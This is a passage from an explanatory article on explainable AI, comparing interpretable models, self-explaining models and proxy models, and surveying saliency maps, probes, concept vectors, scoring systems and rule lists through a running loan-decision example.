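# Three categories of explainable AI: interpretable models, models that output explanations, and white-box proxy models

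## The three categories and the problem they address

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Many of its methods fall into three categories: interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to read; models that output an explanation along with their answer; and white-box proxy models, which are readable models fitted to imitate an opaque model that stays in use. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built a four-year programme around a version of this division. Later surveys have repeated it, amended it or divided the field differently.

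Machine learning made AI systems harder to explain. Early systems mostly worked by logical inference over symbols, and a trace of their inference steps could serve as the basis of an explanation, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. A learned model forms its own internal representations from data, and nobody writes out the steps it follows. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular image-classification network that has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about ten billion arithmetic operations.

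### Black boxes and the people who ask about them

A model is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two causes: the function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, is proprietary, so publishing it would remove at least the secrecy. Publishing a deep neural network would help much less because, as Speith (2022) points out in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, a person can have every weight of the network and still understand almost nothing about it. In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, a printout of all the parameters and operations is a perfectly complete explanation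 but not an interpretable one.

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loans. An applicant has an income of 32,000, debts equal to 45% of that income, and two late payments. The model estimates a 0.71 probability of default, so the lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

Different people want different explanations from an AI system. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four groups. Users, here the loan officers, want grounds for trusting or overruling a recommendation. The people affected want to know whether the lender treated them fairly and what they could change to get a different result. Regulators want to know that decisions are fair across the population. Developers want to find and fix faults, and they can tolerate far more technical detail than the other groups. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) adds bank executives,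 who care little about any one applicant and want assurance that the model as a whole relies on sensible factors.

These needs require explanations of different scope. The applicant needs a local explanation, which covers one decision and the cases close to it. The regulator and the executive need something like a global explanation, which covers the whole model.

Some systems do not need explanations. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where algorithms have worked for years without them. Engineers can describe that problem precisely, and the system only has to avoid collisions well enough. Lending is different because there is no formula for fairness that everyone accepts, although an applicant who gets the loan will probably never ask for reasons.

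### DARPA's three strategies

DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, began the research in 2017 and closed it in 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Gunning presented the three strategies in their shortest form in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides he showed to prospective bidders in August 2016.

"Interpretable models" were "techniques to learn more structured, interpretable, causal models". Gunning and Aha later wrote that early examples included models of causal relationships and Bayesian rule lists, which are ordered if-then rules learned from data.

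"Model induction" meant "techniques to infer an explainable model from any model as a black box". The researcher feeds inputs to the opaque model, observes the outputs, and uses the results to derive a readable model that approximates it. These approximations make up the category of proxy models, also called surrogates.

DARPA's label "deep explanation" covers much more than self-explaining models, which output an explanation together with the answer. The slides define it as "modified deep learning techniques to learn explainable features" and don't mention models that output explanations. By 2019, Gunning and Aha had expanded the definition to include networks that can generate explanations. One idea was to train a second network to write explanations, using methods developed for captioning images. The label also covered work that visualises the layers of an existing network or ties named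 concepts to its nodes. A network built around features that people can name is closer to an interpretable model. Visualising the layers of a trained network is direct examination, in which the researcher studies the opaque model itself rather than building a second model of its behaviour.

DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which it illustrated with a graph that was not based on data. It had a different goal for each strategy. Deep explanation was meant to make deep networks easier to understand while keeping their accuracy. The interpretable models strategy was meant to improve the accuracy of models that were already easy to understand. Model induction was meant to explain any model, including one already in use. DARPA wanted a portfolio of methods from which later designers could choose according to how much accuracy and how much explanation a task required.

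The intended audience was also narrower than the group of people with an interest in a loan decision. Gunning and Aha describe an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Such users should be able to tell why the system did one thing and not another, when it will succeed or fail, when to trust it and perhaps how to correct it. Both work with the system every day, unlike the refused loan applicant, who encounters it once and from the outside.

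### The same categories as learning problems

The division becomes sharper as mathematics. Burkart and Huber start from ordinary supervised learning. There are $n$ past cases. Each has a list of inputs $x_i$ (income, debts, late payments) and a known result $y_i$ (whether that borrower defaulted). An error measure $S$ compares a model's output with the result, and training searches a large set of possible models for the one with the smallest average error. To get an interpretable model, the researcher restricts the search to a set $R$ of models that people can read, for instance decision trees of depth three:

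$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in R} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S\big(w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The result $w^*$ makes the decisions itself. There is no other model to explain.

For the self-explaining model the clearest source is Hind and colleagues. (The third heading in Burkart and Huber's survey, "explanation generation", means something else: a procedure that takes an already trained model and extracts an explanation from it.) In the TED framework, short for Teaching Explanations for Decisions, every training case carries a third item, an explanation $e_i$ that a person supplied. In the same notation, the task is to learn a function $f$ that returns a pair:

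$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S\big(f(x_i),\, (y_i, e_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ can be any kind of model, including a black box. The simplest version of TED merges each answer with its explanation into a single label, trains a standard classifier on these labels, and then separates each predicted label into an answer and an explanation. In an example from the paper, eight patients each receive one of three treatments for one of five reasons, so the three treatment classes become five combined classes. For the lender, "refuse" would become "refuse, debts too high", "refuse, income too low" and so on.

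This changes what data the lender needs. *TED* describes a new loan officer who learns from a supervisor's decisions and stated reasons, so $y_i$ is a past decision to approve or refuse. A follow-up, *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), acknowledges that the method works best when people produce the label and the explanation at the same time. It is much harder to explain from the application alone why a borrower later defaulted. A lender with thousands of repayment records but no written reasons can train an interpretable model but can't train TED.

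The proxy model solves a third problem, in which $b$ is the black box:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in R} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} S\big(w(x),\, b(x)\big)$$

The proxy's formula differs from the interpretable model's mainly in replacing $y_i$ with $b(x)$. The proxy learns from the black box's outputs rather than from records of who defaulted. For the applicant above, its target is 0.71 even if that output is wrong, so a good proxy will reproduce the black box's mistakes. The proxy is global if the set $\mathcal{X}$ covers the training data or a fair sample of applicants, and local if $\mathcal{X}$ contains only cases close to one applicant. The error measure $S$ now expresses fidelity, which is how closely the proxy's outputs match the black box's. A proxy is also a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after the black box is trained and without changing it.

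The formulas are so similar that one algorithm can serve in both roles. For example, IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit (AIX360), which Arya and colleagues describe, contains a method that learns a short set of logical rules. The method produces an interpretable model when trained on loan records, and a proxy to show the executive when trained on the predictions of the bank's existing model. The category depends on which model the lender actually uses.

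### How other classifications cut the field

The oldest and most common way to divide explainable AI is into models that are readable by design and post-hoc methods for those that are not. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) treat these as two schools of thought with incompatible beliefs about which models people can explain. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) is organised around the same two-part scheme. The scheme has no obvious place for self-explaining models, which produce an answer and an explanation together. Madsen and colleagues count these among three newer approaches that fit neither school.

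Authors who use finer categories tend to arrive at something like DARPA's three. Hind and colleagues sorted earlier work into making models interpretable, building a simpler second model, and generating written rationales. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which draws on more than 50 earlier surveys, distinguishes intrinsically interpretable, self-explaining and post-hoc approaches. It adds "blended" models, which set readable parts inside an opaque whole. Gilpin and colleagues instead classify explanations by whether they concern a network's processing (why this input led to that output) or its representations (what information the network holds), with a further class for networks designed to explain themselves. They group proxies with salience maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most, because both simplify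 the processing.

| Classification | Interpretable model | Self-explaining model | Proxy model | Direct examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunning and Aha | Interpretable models | Deep explanation | Model induction | Partly under deep explanation |
| Burkart and Huber | White-box model learning | No separate category | Surrogate model fitting | Explanation generation |
| Arya and colleagues | Directly interpretable | Self-explaining | Post-hoc, mostly "surrogate" | Post-hoc, "features" or "visualize" |
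| Schwalbe and Finzel | Intrinsically interpretable | Self-explaining | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Outside their focus on deep networks | Explanation-producing systems | Explanations of processing | Explanations of processing or of representations |

The taxonomies agree more on the categories than on which methods belong in them. Schwalbe and Finzel call prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing patches of it with stored examples, self-explaining, while Madsen and colleagues call them intrinsically interpretable. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) lists "self-explaining neural networks" under interpretable models, despite their name. In a single paper, Arya and colleagues classify TED as self-explaining in their taxonomy but group it with the directly interpretable methods in their software, because it too trains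 a model directly from labelled data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also blurs the boundary of the proxy category by defining every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler description that answers chosen causal questions about a system. This definition lets a researcher use statistics to ask whether the evidence singles out one explanation or fits several incompatible ones equally well. But it also hides a practical difference. A proxy in the narrower sense takes in the applicant's file and returns its own prediction, so anyone can run it and count how often it agrees with the original, an advantage that Gilpin and colleagues stress. A feature attribution can't be checked this way because it makes no predictions and only lists how much each input contributed to one output.

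Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or propose taxonomies, and found four ways of building them: by how a method works, by what it produces, by several independent dimensions such as local versus global, or by a mixture of these. The papers shared only a few distinctions, chiefly readable-by-design versus post-hoc and local versus global. Two of them divide attribution methods into those that perturb the input and those that exploit the network's structure or gradients, but they classify DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients in opposite ways. The papers also classify LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single decision, as a surrogate model, as "explanation by simplification" and as a feature importance method. The first two labels mean the same thing, and the third also fits because LIME's linear model shows which features mattered.

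Speith argues that authors present categories as mutually exclusive when a method can belong to several at once. That seems right, and it applies to the three categories too. They are most useful for identifying which model in a given system produces the reason when the applicant asks why, and whether that model also made the decision.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what produced the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. Fidelity is a third quality, which readers can easily mistake for faithfulness.

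Suppose the lender's network uses income and debts but not late payments. In the lender's records, people with heavy debts also tend to pay late. A proxy with the single rule "refuse anyone with two or more late payments" might then match the network's decisions for nine applicants in ten, including this one. Its fidelity would be 90%, even though late payments played no part in the network's decisions. An applicant who waited for the late payments to drop off the record before reapplying would get 0.71 again. Rudin makes the same argument about predictions of rearrest. Criminal history and age correlate with race, so a proxy could match a model's outputs with a rule about race even if the model never used race.

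Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If a proxy's predictions differ from the network's, its reasoning must differ too, so low fidelity can show that the proxy is unfaithful. But as in the loan example, two models can make the same predictions while reasoning differently, so high fidelity cannot show that a proxy is faithful.

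Self-explaining models can most easily produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. If the lender trains one on officers' written reasons, it might return "refuse, debts too high". An officer would find this plausible because a colleague would have written the same thing. Hind and colleagues evaluate such explanations the way they evaluate the answers, by comparing them with the explanations that people supplied for the test cases. A good score shows that the model has learned which reasons officers give for which files, but it is no evidence of how the model arrived at the refusal. Madsen and colleagues see the same problem in large language models, where the people who write or rate the training explanations cannot see how the model works, so training rewards convincing explanations. Conversely, a full listing of the network's arithmetic would be entirely faithful, but no applicant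 would accept it as a reason.

One way to involve people in the test without asking for their opinion is to measure simulatability, which is how well someone who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. In what Jacovi and Goldberg call forward simulation, a person sees the input and the explanation but has no access to the model, and predicts its decision. An older, stricter definition, which Burkart and Huber take from the researcher Zachary Lipton, requires that a person be able to work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time, which is possible only for small models. Forward simulation is easier to pass, and it has the same weakness as fidelity. For example, an officer using the late-payment rule would predict the network's decision correctly nine times in ten.

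Usefulness is also an unreliable sign that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

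A very small interpretable model avoids these problems, since a three-line rule, for example, is both the computation and its explanation. For other models, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a component of neural networks that weights parts of the input. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation simpler than its model will be faithful on every input, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes-or-no verdict. How to measure those degrees is still an open problem. Part of Sun's thesis tests how reliable the existing measures of faithfulness are.

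## Examining an opaque network directly

Direct examination requires only the trained network, so it is the baseline for judging whether interpretable, self-explaining and proxy models are an improvement. The techniques differ in how much access they require. Changing the inputs works even on a secret model such as COMPAS, if someone can query it. Saliency maps, probes and concept matching require access to the network's parameters or its activations, the numbers its internal units compute while producing an output.

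### Changing one input

The simplest experiment is to change one input, hold the others fixed and run the model again. If $b$ is the black box and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the case with input $i$ changed or removed, the effect of that input is

$$\alpha_i = b(x) - b(x_{\setminus i})$$

Lowering the refused loan applicant's debts from 45% to 35% of income might reduce the estimated probability of default from 0.71 to 0.48, while deleting both late payments might leave it at 0.71. The lender may conclude that this change in debts affects the network's output and that this applicant's late payments do not. The proxy with the late-payment rule would give the wrong answer here. When applied to images, this method is called occlusion. As Gilpin and colleagues describe it, the researcher covers one part of the picture at a time and maps where this changes the output.

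The result applies only to the change tested. Suppose a network rejects anyone with either high debts or a low income, and an applicant has both. Correcting only one of them would not change the decision, so a careless reader would conclude that neither matters.

Removing an input is harder to interpret than changing it, because the removed value has to be replaced with something. For example, an applicant with an income of zero may be unlike anyone in the lender's records. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that common replacements, such as zeros or random words, are unlike anything in the model's training data, so the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates. They have a stake in the comparison because they work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models, but the objection is sound. It applies equally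 to SHAP, a popular attribution method that combines many such replacements.

### Saliency maps

An image contains hundreds of thousands of input numbers, and testing them one at a time is slow. Anyone with the network's parameters can instead compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to every input at once:

$$E_i(x) = \frac{\partial b(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $b(x)$ is the score for one class, such as "zebra". A saliency map shows these slopes as a picture, in which the brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would affect the score most.

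A tiny change is rarely what people have in mind. They want to know what would happen without the stripes, and the slope answers that only if the network is roughly linear over so large a change. A score can also level off once the evidence is strong, which leaves almost no slope on the very pixels that produced it. Integrated gradients, a later method, addresses this by adding up the slopes along a path from a blank baseline image $\bar{x}$ to the real one:

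$$E_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial b(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Other variants average the maps of several noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) or discard negative slopes on the way back through the network (Guided Backprop). Many were attractive because their pictures looked cleaner.

Saliency maps can mislead people even when they look clean. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with words written across the bottom, then removed the words to find out whether each network had relied on the photograph or the caption. They showed saliency maps from two of these networks to 50 crowdworkers and asked them to judge how much the photograph and the caption each mattered to the network. The workers judged correctly 52% of the time, compared with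 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### The weight-randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that does not depend on how a map looks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing learned remained. At each stage they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. They mainly tested Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

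| Method | What it computes | Result after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score at each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Regions of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average slope | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Slope multiplied by pixel value | Looks similar, but the signs are lost |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes summed along a path from a baseline | Looks similar, but the signs are lost |
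| Guided Backprop | Gradient without the negative slopes | Map stays the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Map stays the same |

Scrambling a network destroys what it learned about birds, so if a method draws the same bird for the scrambled network as for the trained one, the drawing cannot show what the trained network learned. An engineer using Guided Backprop to look for a fault would see the same map whether or not the network worked. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class.

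The maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. An edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues explained this using a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across the image. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up even when the filter is random. Methods that multiply by the input have a simpler problem, because a picture multiplied by noise still looks like the picture.

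These results cover the methods of 2018. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the test on two convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The plain gradient again changed the most, or nearly the most, on all three, as did Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks. LRP-ε, which passes relevance scores backwards instead of gradients, kept the most structure on one of them, with a rank correlation of 0.34 between the maps before and after. But the paper cites a 2023 finding that these similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some structure from the input survives when the scrambling starts at the top layer, so a poor score is weaker evidence against a method than it once seemed.

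*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. Developers of new methods now routinely run the test. For instance, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that searches for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. Its maps also resemble edge drawings, but on 100 images the regions selected before and after full scrambling overlapped by only 4%. This rules out a pure edge detector, but the selected pixels may still not be the right ones.

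Other metrics have problems too. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) ranks eleven attribution methods on eight networks by five metrics. On one metric, labelled FC, the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

Random networks are also a useful control for methods other than saliency maps. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, attribution, probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using the standard analyses of the time.

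### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. The researcher runs many labelled inputs through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits the probe to them without changing the network. Most probes are linear, meaning they predict the property from a weighted sum of the activations. Training and testing a linear probe gives the researcher an accuracy figure and a direction in activation space along which the property seems to vary.

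Late payments correlate with heavy debts in the lender's records, so a probe could predict late payments from the network's activations well above chance, even though the network does not use them. An auditor who took the probe's accuracy as evidence of use would wrongly conclude that the network relies on late payments. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but sometimes it does not show that the network encoded it, because the probe may have computed it itself.

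*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn a task. One probe was trained to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and a second to predict random tags. Each word in the vocabulary kept the same random tag wherever it occurred, so the second probe could learn this control task only by memorising the tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe was about as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but it was much better at memorising the random tags, at 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

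Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4). One proposed explanation is that the first layer just makes it easier to identify which word is present. Accuracy may still be too coarse a measure. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes an alternative by Voita and Titov, who measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the help of the activations. At one layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, but the labels took 85 kilobits to transmit for the real task and 470 for the control.

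### From presence to use

Control tasks cannot show whether the network uses the information. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it had found, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Since any deletion might do damage, they compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

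| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Deleting part-of-speech information greatly reduced its accuracy, while deleting information about where phrases start did not reduce it at all, although a probe could detect both. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deleting a property reduced BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also needs information about grammatical dependencies, but that result is hard to interpret because removing this information meant deleting 738 of BERT's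 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

The phrase result also needs qualifying, because it comes from inputs that included the word BERT had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. BERT may also have used that information in an earlier layer.

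Erasing information about phrase ends, a yes-or-no property, took eleven rounds of deletion. Deleting one direction and finding no effect would therefore prove little, which is also the main argument of *Refit the Probe* (2026).

A gentler intervention replaces information instead of erasing it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model. They then took the activations for one person, copied in another person's value along the probe's direction, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the second person's. The probe that fitted the birth years best had no effect and left the error at 13.7. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the years less well but cut the error to 7.1. A direction optimised for the intervention cut it to 6.4.

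The reason is visible in the formula for a probe's weight along each principal direction $v$ of the activations:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

The numerator is the covariance between the activations along $v$ and the target $f$, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the activations along $v$, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is the penalty. With no penalty, the denominator is near zero for a direction along which the activations barely vary, so a small chance covariance produces a very large weight, and the probe ends up pointing mostly in that direction. The penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator away from zero.

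Testing on held-out data does not always expose the fault. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the unpenalised probe predicted better than the penalised one even on such data, but still had no effect on the output. Their theory covers probes for continuous quantities, whereas most probes are classifiers, and they tested only one large model. Interventions can also mislead if they push activations to values that never occur naturally, so Emneby and colleagues copied values from real prompts.

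### Matching units and directions to concepts

A probe starts from a property and looks for it anywhere in a layer. Network dissection starts from a single unit and looks for the concept that best describes it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a set of images with labels, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and legs. They ran the images through a network and marked, for each unit, the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. Then they computed the overlap between those places $M$ and the labelled area $L$ for each concept, summed over the relevant images:

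$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, but the paper reports that other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks. In the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that they could interpret, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

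Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random combinations of units do. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, mixing every unit with the others. This loses no information, because a later layer can undo the rotation, but the number of distinct concept detectors fell by 80%. The matches therefore depend on how the network happened to arrange its information, and an equally accurate network can be far less readable.

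Concept activation vectors drop the assumption that a concept has its own unit. An analyst collects pictures of, say, striped things and some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary is the direction of "striped". Kim and colleagues then used gradients to measure how a class score $h$ responds to a small step in that direction from the activations $f(x)$:

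$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The final score is the share of pictures of the class, such as zebras, for which $S(x)$ is positive. Unlike a probe's accuracy, it measures sensitivity, but it counts a tiny positive effect the same as a large one. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and dropped concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5.

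More repetitions solve only part of the problem. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of the vector falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random examples. But in *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed that the vector can depend strongly on the analyst's rather arbitrary choice of which kind of non-concept examples to use.

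The direction may also represent something other than the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts, such as "horse", and collected pictures without horses that the horse classifier had labelled as horse pictures. They then trained a second classifier using only those mistakes as positive examples. Although their training data contained no examples of the concepts, these second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy at recognising them, compared with 81% for the normal ones. Much of what the normal horse classifier detects must therefore be the setting in which horses appear.

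Linear probes and concept vectors can give auditors false alarms. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope-lens artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on the artefact. They then audited it on images where the artefact often accompanied melanoma. As that correlation increased, a linear probe assigned the artefact more importance, up to 12% of the total over 18 concepts and classes. Concept vectors also flagged it. Their own method measures how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome, and it attributed less than 1% to the artefact in the last two layers. It also showed that the artefact was present in the network's early layers and filtered out later.

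### The real model in fragments

All these experiments measure the network that makes the decisions, so they don't rely on a second model matching it. Interpreting the results still takes someone who knows both the network and the subject. Kim and colleagues applied concept vectors to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and found it sensitive to aneurysms when assigning grade 1, though doctors associate them with a higher grade. This finding was useful only because they also knew that the model often graded mild cases as moderate, and a doctor could say that aneurysms should count for less at grade 1. Someone also had to choose the concept and gather pictures of it.

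The audit also covers only the concepts someone thought to look for. Network dissection cannot label a unit whose concept is missing from its image set. Rane and colleagues partly address this by reporting the share of a layer's variation that no listed concept explains, though this does not identify what does explain it.

One experiment may satisfy the refused applicant if it shows that lower debts would have lowered the estimate. A regulator would need many experiments and would have to work out how their results fit together.

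## Models simple enough to read

If the lender uses a readable model, the regulator can skip the experiments and read the rules that make the decisions. Training can restrict the search to readable models and also favour the simplest of them. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) minimise the average error plus a penalty that grows as the model gets harder to read. The penalty may count the inputs in a scoring system, the rules in a rule list or the leaves of a tree. Its weight sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for readability.

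### Scoring systems

A linear model, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, is sparse if most of the weights are zero, so that only a few inputs count. A scoring system is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, or points, which lets people use it without a calculator. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores 4 or more on this one:

| Condition | Points | This applicant |
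|---|---|---|
| Income under 35,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Debts above 40% of income | 2 | 2 |
| Each late payment | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 |

The applicant scores 5, so the lender refuses the loan. The sum that produces this decision also explains it and shows what would reverse it. The applicant has to lose two points, which they could do by reducing debts to 40% of income or by waiting until both late payments drop off the record. A raise to 35,000 would remove only one point, but a raise to 36,000 would be enough, because the debts of 14,400 would then be exactly 40% of income and the score would fall to 2.

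The regulator can write out the whole policy just as easily. Applicants with both a low income and heavy debts get a loan only if they have no late payments. The limit is one late payment for applicants with only heavy debts, two for those with only a low income, and three for those with neither.

Doctors have used scoring systems for decades, often without learning them from data. A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. The developers of SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, started from logistic regression, a linear model whose output is converted into a probability. They multiplied its weights by ten and rounded them. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for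 Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) argues that rounding can make a model much less accurate. For example, weights of 0.6 and 1.4 both round to 1, although the second input should count more than twice as much as the first.

Their method, SLIM, searches directly for the best whole-number points $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda\in\mathcal{L}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[y_i\lambda^{\top}x_i\le 0\right] + C_0\|\lambda\|_0$$

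The first term is the share of past cases that the model gets wrong, with the results $y_i$ coded as 1 or −1. The second counts the inputs that receive any points, and $\mathcal{L}$ restricts the points to a set such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. SLIM drops an input if doing so lowers accuracy by less than the constant $C_0$. If $C_0$ is 0.01, income stays in the model only if removing it would cause errors in at least another 1% of cases. Users can add other limits, such as a maximum rate of false alarms.

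SLIM produces yes-or-no decisions, whereas a risk score attaches a probability to each total, so the lender can choose the cut-off later. In CHADS₂, the risk rises from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presents RiskSLIM, a method that learns such scores and certifies that no other score within the chosen limits fits the training data better. If the score still performs poorly, the developer knows that the limits are too strict and that a better search would not help. This kind of exact search becomes slow on larger problems. *FasterRisk* (2022) describes a quicker algorithm that returns a pool of good scores for the user to choose from.

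### Rule lists and CORELS

In a rule list, the first if-then rule that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used an algorithm called CORELS to learn one that predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
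3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. Anyone can see from the first rule that the list predicts a new offence for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record, and can object to that. The order of the rules also matters. A 19-year-old woman with two prior offences gets the prediction in the last line because she meets none of the first three conditions.

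CORELS searches for the list $d$ that minimises

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

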